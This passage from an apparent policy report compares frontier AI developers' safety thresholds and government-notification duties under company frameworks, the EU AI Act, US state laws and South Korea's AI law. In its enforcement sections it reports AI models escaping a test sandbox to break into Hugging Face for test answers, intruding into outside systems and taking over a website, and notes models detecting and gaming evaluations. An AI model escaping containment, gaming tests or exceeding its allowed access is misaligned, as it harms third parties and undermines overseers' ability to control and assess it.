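Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed a separate process for security risks instead of returning extreme risks to the agenda of the next summit, in India. He thought that mixing them with inclusion and economic growth would weaken the work on all of them. The British and American institutes would test frontier models together before release, and could later bring in allied countries with leading AI industries. This process might produce warnings sooner than a summit of a hundred countries, but most of the governments that signed in Paris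 would not take part.

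## What company frameworks say about thresholds and telling governments

Neither summit obliged companies to warn foreign governments, so any such promise would have to come from the companies' own safety frameworks. A few frameworks mention telling a government about a dangerous model, but none of these clauses names a foreign state, and the firmest one has been removed. The thresholds also differ so much that a model that crosses one company's threshold may not cross another's.

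Anthropic has issued five versions of its framework in 2026. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework version 2 dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework version 3.0 from September 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared those versions in July 2026.

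### Thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The three companies all worry about biological weapons and about AI that speeds up AI research. They differ most on cyberattacks.

| Area | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage; a separate threshold for novel weapons | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats. Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or doing all the technical work without a human | Help for actors with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
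| Cyberattacks | None | High: removing bottlenecks to larger operations, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: doing comparable work against hardened targets with little or no human help | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| AI research | Models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress | A category called "AI Self-improvement" | A set of thresholds for machine-learning research |

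OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its High threshold, and also during development for one that reaches its Critical threshold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for misaligned systems, meaning AI that might act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic's threshold applies once people rely on a system so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

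The biological thresholds use different baselines for measuring a model's help, though they look similar. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with a novice using the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team could do without a scarce specialist the team would have needed with only the best models of 2023. Fixed baselines are sensible in one respect, because they stop a company from arguing that its new model adds little to what last year's models could do. But a test result that shows a large gain over the 2021 baseline might show a smaller one over the 2023 baseline, so an official can't assume that two companies reporting "uplift" mean the same amount.

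On cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, but OpenAI's depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much additional harm would follow. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, for example if it can automate an attack but few attackers would be able to use it. OpenAI's Critical level has no equivalent at the other two companies.

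Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy described a worrying level of cyber ability but said the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". The February 2026 rewrite removed the category without defining either. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company still tests for cyber abilities, but the policy doesn't commit it to any safeguards in response to the results. Two months after the rewrite, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, though no threshold in its policy required it to.

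Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the most precise of its four, and it has needed the most revision. It is crossed if the company sees or expects the rate of progress to double, and if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling. Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, and a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic clarified the definition in April and revised it again in July, when it ruled out cases where AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. It acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

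### What the frameworks commit companies to

Three of the twelve frameworks that METR reviewed in December 2025, those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, had no capability thresholds. Cohere's covers harms such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs, which are much less severe than the risks the Seoul text addresses.

In paragraph IV, the strongest of the Seoul commitments, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't bring below the threshold. METR also counted how many frameworks had conditions for halting either activity eighteen months after Seoul, and found nine that did for deployment and eight for development. Only six of the twenty signatories had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon and xAI, for instance, had conditions for stopping a release but none for stopping development. Anthropic has since made its provisions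 on halting conditional on what competitors do.

METR recorded whether each element was present, while Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much the same twelve frameworks commit companies to. They based 65 weighted criteria on established risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored every company on every criterion and published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

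The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company could have reached 54% by copying the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion. The gap between this combined best score and the median was widest in governance, where they were 75% and 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it will accept. Many thresholds use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept to them. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. They conclude that the frameworks may work better for helping companies improve their own practice than for letting others hold them to account.

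Stelling and colleagues based these percentages on what companies had written down, so a careless company could outscore a careful one with a thin document. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they accept that scoring involves judgement. A framework for a technology a few years old was also unlikely to match the nuclear industry's rules. The scores are better evidence of how little an outsider can learn from the frameworks than of how dangerous each company is. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite.

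Anterola and colleagues write that companies often use internal tests that nobody else can run to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so third parties struggle to check the result or compare it with another company's. A company with a weak threshold can then claim to have made much the same promise as a company with a strict one, which puts pressure on the strict company to relax its threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for every company and a shared way of measuring it, while leaving companies free to set stricter thresholds.

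Shared tests would have limits too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the International AI Safety Report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It is reassuring that these companies acted without proof that a model had crossed a threshold, but a government waiting for a company to announce a definite crossing might therefore wait a long time.

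### Measuring thresholds by expected harm

To compare thresholds that companies have written in different terms, Anterola and colleagues convert them into expected harm. For each type of attack they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack

They do this once for a world with the AI model and once for a world without it. The difference is the harm the model adds, and summing the differences across all types of attack gives the total added harm. A model could raise any of the three quantities.

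Here is an invented example for one type of cyberattack on medium-sized companies.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 45 |
| Harm per success | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $225 million |

The model adds $125 million a year. It would have added $50 million if it had only encouraged more attempts, and the same amount if it had only made each attempt more likely to succeed. The remaining $25 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often. A test that measures only the model's skill would miss the effect of the extra attempts.

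When an attack has several stages that must all work, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If an attacker has a 50% chance at each of three stages, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. A model that raises each chance to 70% raises the total to about 34%. So modest help at every stage can nearly triple the number of successful attacks.

Anterola and colleagues also multiply the added harm by a number that depends on how the company releases the model. The multiplier is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers and lower if only vetted customers can. It can be higher than 1 if the company publishes the weights, since users can then copy the model and strip out its safeguards. Suppose the multiplier is 0.2 for vetted customers and 2 for published weights. The added harm in the example, $125 million at a multiplier of 1, becomes $25 million or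 $250 million. If the limit is $100 million in all three cases, the model is under it with vetted customers and over it in the other two.

The low figure for vetted customers holds only as long as nobody steals the weights, so a foreign government has reason to want notice of a model's abilities even when the developer has restricted access.

The method's weak point is its numbers, and Anterola and colleagues describe their values for cyberattacks as assumptions chosen for illustration. They start from an estimate of about $500 billion a year in total damage worldwide, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. They rely on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network to assess models' abilities, which is repeatable but doesn't show how often real attacks succeed. They have the least evidence on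 how much restricted access reduces harm, the quantity that changed the answer in the example. A regulator could use the method now to compare companies' assumptions, but not to decide that one model adds $125 million and another $90 million.

Anterola and colleagues don't offer a figure for biological weapons, because the evidence is too thin to defend one. Instead, they use the formula to identify which evidence is missing. The formula requires the number of attempts, their success rate and the typical harm. Cybercrime has at least some data on each, from hundreds of thousands of complaints a year, damage surveys and repeatable tests. Large biological attacks are so rare that nobody can reliably estimate any of the three, and a small error in a tiny probability makes an enormous difference when the possible harm is a pandemic. Laboratory trials could show whether a model helps novices,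 but Anthropic's own trial gave an ambiguous result.

The biological thresholds therefore still describe what a model can do, with no agreed amount of harm attached. This doesn't justify withholding notice, because a government can prepare for a model that helps novices make a known pathogen without knowing whether the model raises the yearly risk by 0.01% or by 1%.

AI research needs a different approach because faster research could worsen many dangers at once and does not lead to any single type of attack. Anterola and colleagues propose measuring AI progress, establishing its normal trend and checking whether a model breaks it. They think a common minimum is already workable here because it would cover the language all three companies use. Anthropic's experience in November 2026, described below, suggests that it will still be hard to agree on whether a model has broken the trend.

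### The clauses on telling governments

A company's thresholds show foreign governments what it considers dangerous, but the parts of its framework that determine whether those governments learn of a crossing are much less developed.

| Framework | Whom the company would tell | How firm the wording is | Foreign state named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A "relevant U.S. Government entity" | A promise | No |
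| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No government | None | No |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate government authorities" | An aim | No |
| xAI | Law enforcement | Something it "may" do | No |
| Several others | No government | None | No |

The notification clause in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was stronger than the Seoul text. In Seoul, companies agreed only that they "should" share more information with their home governments "as appropriate", while Anthropic said it would notify the U.S. government. The clause let Anthropic choose which agency to notify, and it did not cover foreign governments.

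Google DeepMind's wording is weaker but broader. "Appropriate government authorities" could include foreign ones, and British officials would have a good claim to be among them because the laboratory is in London and its parent company is in California. But the company decides which authorities are appropriate, and it only aims to inform them, so it could fail to do so without breaking a commitment.

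xAI's clause has an odd recipient for a warning about a model's abilities. Police forces can act against someone who is planning an attack. If a test shows only that a model could help with one, no crime has taken place, and the offices with the most to do are those that protect public health or computer networks.

OpenAI's thresholds, in the wording that METR collected, lead to safeguards and security controls. They don't lead to a message to any government.

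Anthropic's promise to the US government is absent from version 3.4. The changelog doesn't mention the removal, but its entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 list only smaller changes, so Anthropic probably dropped it in the February rewrite. A charitable explanation is that laws had begun to require reports, and Anthropic says it covers legal requirements in separate documents. If so, the company replaced a voluntary promise with legal requirements, which can be narrower.

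Version 3.4 provides a fair amount of information to other audiences. Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and certain internal ones. It will give the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, and will also give the report to its board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company. When a report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and important parts are missing from the public version, at least one outside reviewer must see it almost in full, and Anthropic will ask for public comments within 30 days. The policy can therefore give an independent evaluator such as METR a stronger claim to the details than any government has. On novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic will share recommendations with "policymakers" for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. That term could include foreign policymakers,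 but recommendations about a type of threat would not tell them that a model had crossed a threshold.

Between regular reports, Anthropic will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in use inside the company could pose much greater risks than earlier models. This is the closest thing in the policy to a deadline for notice, and anyone could read the analysis. But the 30-day rule applies only to risks from misalignment and automated research. Biological risk triggers an extra report only when the company releases a significantly more capable model to the public.

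Suppose the invented developer from the earlier sections had adopted version 3.4, and that Model C crossed the biological threshold in June and went on sale in September. In June, the policy would not require the developer to publish anything about the crossing, because the danger is biological and the model would not yet be public. A foreign health ministry would get its first analysis around the time the first customers got the model.

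Chinese developers outside the Seoul commitments have published even less. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* says that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence but has not published the results. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework is more detailed and sets red lines for biological threats, cyber offence and loss of control. Crossing one can lead to restrictions on development or release.

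### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

The removal of the notice to Washington was a small part of the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes Anthropic's earlier promise to pause as a binary trigger. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) the company replaced it with a set of commitments that depend on its competitors, which remain in version 3.4:

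- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the AI-research threshold, and clearly no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

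These rules don't cover what seems to be the most likely situation, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the rules don't cover.

The company also now publishes two standards for each threshold, one for what it plans to do regardless of others and one for what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. For novel biological and chemical weapons, the industry standard is security and safeguards that would probably defeat even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses. It may do more than it plans, but it has openly declined to promise the measures it considers necessary.

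Paragraph IV of the Seoul text lets a company continue only if the residual risk would stay below its threshold, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. Anthropic could reply that its capability thresholds only mark the point where more safeguards are needed, and that the intolerable level of risk is higher. But its policy doesn't clearly state that level, and paragraph II requires companies to set one. Under version 3.4 Anthropic can also weigh a model's risks against its benefits and argue that other developers' models make its own contribution to the danger smaller, a comparison the Seoul text doesn't include. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the report.

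Dropping the cyber category is easier to defend under the commitments' wording. Paragraph II covers "severe risks" without listing them, so a company can decide that cyberattacks don't qualify. That position is especially difficult for Anthropic, which held back a model because of the risk of cyberattacks.

The revision did better on openness. Paragraph VII calls for public transparency about how a company carries out its commitments, and the old policy had no regular report on the overall danger from all the company's models. Anthropic must now say in each report whether it believes it has crossed its thresholds, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also say when it has redacted something. Foreign governments can now see more of what Anthropic thinks about its models, though they have lost most of the assurance that it would stop.

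Anthropic worries that less careful rivals would take the lead if responsible developers paused alone, and argues that those developers would also lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy and had openly said so. He thinks it had been easy to get the wrong impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably.

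The blogger thezvi answers in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the company's promises when making important decisions, and that the company broke them. The right to revise is a weak defence, because a promise to stop gives others very little assurance if the company can change it. Karnofsky's point shows that careful readers had been warned, and the competitive argument may be correct, but it concerns what Anthropic should do now. It doesn't make the earlier assurance more reliable for those who planned around it. A foreign government with no right to be told when a threshold was crossed had only the promise to stop as protection.

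OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar reservations. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI also considers "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what others already create, and that Google DeepMind says its approach will protect society only if other organisations do the same. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure themselves against each other, standards could fall at all of them.

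### A crossing announced to investors

In November 2026, Anthropic announced in a document for prospective shareholders that it had met its AI-research threshold.

Anthropic was preparing to sell stock to the public and had filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this prospectus with later versions. In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amended version on 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

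The evidence put Anthropic close to the threshold. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. One day before the November filing, Anthropic also published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but called that judgement uncertain.

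Both statements can be true, since the first is about the company's expected progress and the second is about one model. Acting on expectations is also sensible, because by the time test scores prove that research has sped up, the faster research has already happened. But a forecast is harder to check than a test result. Zinner points out that the filing neither identifies the future models nor gives the size or timing of the speed-up Anthropic expects from them. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from passing on the forecasts it had seen.

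The filing gave governments some notice. It was public, so officials in London, Seoul and Beijing could read it at the same time as officials in Washington. But they would have had to be following amendments to a share prospectus, and they would have learned that a threshold had been met, but not enough to prepare for what came next. The US government received the filing through its securities regulator, whose job is to protect investors. Version 3.4 did not require Anthropic to contact anyone else in government, at home or abroad.

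The policy's commitments to delay apply to models past the threshold, including one that Anthropic will "imminently develop", but only if the company is clearly ahead or all its rivals have strong safeguards. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, which was more than its rules clearly demanded. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without having bound itself in advance. But such caution is limited, because holding back a public release doesn't prevent a company from using new models for its own research, where the danger behind this threshold arises. And in *We Must Pace the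 Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

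## Reporting laws since 2025 and the foreign authorities they reach

No leading American developer has firmly promised to warn a foreign government about a dangerous model, but those that offer their models in Europe are now legally required to report to the European Commission. Such duties are still unusual. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management was voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. Three American states have passed reporting laws, and South Korea has an AI law that covers some foreign companies. None of these laws requires a company to tell anyone within days that a model has crossed one of its thresholds.

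### The EU's rule for the largest models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a scale that could affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the US order that Trump rescinded. Training a model with that much computation cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

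The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets this condition, or once the developer knows that it will. Recital 112 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, notes that developers can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold, because they reserve computing power for large training runs well in advance. For example, a hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations that lasts 100 days at a constant speed would pass 10²⁵ operations at the end of the second day, but the two weeks may have started when the company reserved the chips.

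The Commission can thus learn about a model months before the public does, but it learns only that the model is large. A developer could send a complete notification for model C in the invented example before anyone had run the virology test. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets, so officials in London or Tokyo can at least see which models it has classified this way.

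The duties apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* explains. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a company from outside the EU must first appoint a representative there to deal with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

### What signatories of the Code of Practice report

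Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document that independent experts drafted. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter sets out what they must send to the AI Office and when.

| What the company sends | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Its full safety framework, unredacted | The company approves the framework or an update | Five business days |
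| A Model Report, with test results and safeguards | The company places the model on the EU market | By that date, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report and the AI Office accepts its good faith |
| An updated Model Report | The company approves an update, which it must do at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions | Five business days |
| A first incident report | A model contributes to serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days after the company learns of the model's involvement |
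| The same | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Five days |
| The same | A death | Ten days |
| The same | Other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The framework must include something close to an early warning. For each risk that a company divides into tiers (the Code's version of thresholds), it must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. After model B scored 61, the invented developer would have had to tell the AI Office roughly when it expected a model to score 70. The estimate may be a range or a set of probabilities, so a company could make it too vague to be useful. It may also be out of date, because a company need only review its framework every 12 months unless it sees a reason to do so sooner.

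In the earlier example, British testers might have tested model C only with its filter on. Model Reports solve this problem because signatories must use them to compare a model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers have drawn out everything it can do. Signatories must also include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office would therefore see that model C completed 74 tasks without the filter and 12 with it.

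Companies may redact a Model Report only where national security laws require it. This exception gives a developer's home government some control over what the Commission learns. If the US government classified the virology results, the developer could lawfully leave them out.

Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories have accepted the safety chapter, according to the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, which signed only that chapter. Seven of the nine are American. Meta and NVIDIA are not on the list, nor is any company from China, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates. If a company that has not accepted the chapter offers a large enough model in Europe, the Act still requires it to notify the Commission of the model and report serious incidents "without undue delay",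 but the company has not agreed to the Code's deadlines, which are set in days.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The companies' duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information or access to a model, order safeguards, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and have a model taken off the market. The Commission intends to use these powers when technical talks with a company are not enough.

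The AI Office made its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has few people for this work. Of its 145 staff, 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. She also describes pressure from Washington, where Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" after it fined Google under a different law.

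The first difficult cases concerned models that were still in testing. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the only service connecting their test environment to the outside. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. An Anthropic model also got into three outside organisations' systems that summer.

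Both developers gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to press reports summarised in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), the office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

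Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to such cases, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines arguments for and against covering models that companies use only internally. The exclusion fits a model undergoing a hacking test quite well, but it fits less well once hundreds of employees use a model for their daily work, which is hard to describe as testing. Even then, if the model runs on American servers for American staff, the developer can argue that it never put the model on the EU market.

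OpenAI has reported incidents unevenly. In September the Commission was investigating an incident from May in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took over a German website, and its spokesman confirmed that the company had sent it an incident report (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026)). The Commission also knew about another incident, known as RubyGems, and was in contact with OpenAI about it, but the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) adds that the Act does not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Even so, an American company has now filed an incident report with a foreign authority, which the Seoul commitments did not require.

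### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The version that Counsel Stack publishes requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

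California's statute defines an incident narrowly. KQED describes the definition as covering events that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The statute also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in met none of these conditions, so OpenAI had no duty to report it to California. The company disclosed it anyway and told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

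In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal covers conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. It would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but the law would still not cover a high score on a virology test.

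SB 53 has a second channel that is better suited to unreleased models. Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that the summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Anterola and colleagues note that both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage.

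New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that also requires annual audits by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers there must report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. Incident reporting in Illinois starts in January 2027 and the audits in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice.

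Under all three laws, an American developer would report to an office in its own country. A French or Chinese company that developed a large enough model and did business in those states could have to report to a foreign authority, much as American companies do under the AI Act.

Federal law could still override the state laws. In August 2026 Congress was deadlocked over a national AI law, and the Trump administration was trying to stop states from acting alone. The president can direct government lawyers to challenge a state law, but only Congress or a court can displace one. OpenAI's Chris Lehane expected a national law in early 2027, after a new Congress arrived. The federal government had not replaced its own lapsed reporting duty, and Trump had cancelled a plan to give it power to vet frontier models.

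### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers conduct abroad if it affects Korean users or the Korean market. Developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Foreign companies above a certain size that have no office in the country must appoint a local agent to submit the results.

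An American developer with many Korean users may therefore have to report to the South Korean government on how it manages the risks of its largest models. This duty concerns risk management in general, and the Act sets no deadline in hours or days for reporting a dangerous test result. The Act probably does not cover models without Korean users.

### Passing reports to other governments

Other governments could still benefit from these reports if the recipients shared them. Under the Code, the AI Office must handle companies' submissions in line with Article 78 of the AI Act, which protects trade secrets and other confidential information. The same article allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have agreements with them that guarantee adequate confidentiality.

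The Commission may use this power but is not obliged to. The reference to regulators could also exclude Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), even with an agreement in place, because it tests models but does not regulate them. Within the EU, companies send incident reports to national authorities "as applicable", but frameworks and Model Reports go only to the AI Office, so a health ministry in Berlin would not automatically see the virology results.

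California's rules are narrower. The state may share incident reports with its legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The list does not include foreign governments, and a foreign official could not obtain the reports through a public records request because they are exempt. The law also requires a confidential channel for summaries of risk from internal use, according to Sidley's copy of the bill, and limits access to staff who need to know.

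The US federal government could in principle pass a Californian incident report to an ally, but California would first have to choose to share the report, and the federal government would then have to choose to pass it on. The Seoul drafters may have relied on a similar chain of voluntary steps.

Keeping the reports secret helps protect them from theft and makes companies more willing to be frank. These are mainly reasons not to publish the reports, and they apply much less to sharing them with a government that can protect the information. The California law makes no provision for such sharing.

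### One internal crossing under every law

Suppose the invented developer is based in California, has signed the Code and plans to sell model C in Europe and South Korea in September 2027. On 1 February 2027 it finds that the model completes 74 of the 100 virology tasks and has crossed its threshold. Only the developer's researchers will use the model until September. Nobody has been hurt, and the weights are secure.

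| Authority | What the developer must report before release |
|---|---|
| European AI Office | That the model exceeds the compute threshold, and an earlier estimate of when a crossing might come; not the crossing itself |
| California | Possibly a summary of the risk from internal use, within about three months |
| New York and Illinois | Nothing, because there has been no incident |
| US federal government | Nothing |
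| South Korea | Probably nothing while the model has no Korean users |
| UK and other governments | Nothing |

California is the only authority with a good chance of hearing about the crossing by May, but it may not. The developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use". It could leave out the virology score by arguing that a model that helps novices make a pathogen is dangerous only when novices can use it, and that its own researchers pose no such risk.

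The AI Office would be in a better position to request the test results, because it would know that the model existed and might expect a crossing in early 2027 based on the estimate in the developer's framework. The developer might reply that the Act does not cover a model still in development. If the developer refused, or the office never asked, the office would receive the results with the Model Report in September, seven months after the crossing and around the time of the first sales. If the developer decided never to sell the model in Europe, it would not have to submit a Model Report.

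Suppose that thieves copy the weights in March. Under the Code, the developer would have five days from learning of the theft to report it to the AI Office, unless it successfully argued that an unreleased model was exempt. In California, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The European Commission could therefore learn of the theft while the developer still had no duty to report it to its own state. The British government would depend on someone choosing to pass on the warning.

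## 2026: a restricted model, bilateral agreements and new pledges

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. No rule clearly required Anthropic to warn a foreign government. The company's own policy had dropped the cyber category two months earlier, and the EU's reporting duties mainly concern models that companies offer in Europe. The release therefore shows whom a leading developer chooses to inform.

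### The size of the leap

Anthropic reported in its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's makers. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

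Some experts thought the alarm was overdone. The AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama", according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. Other sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests and that its launch had not caused a catastrophe.

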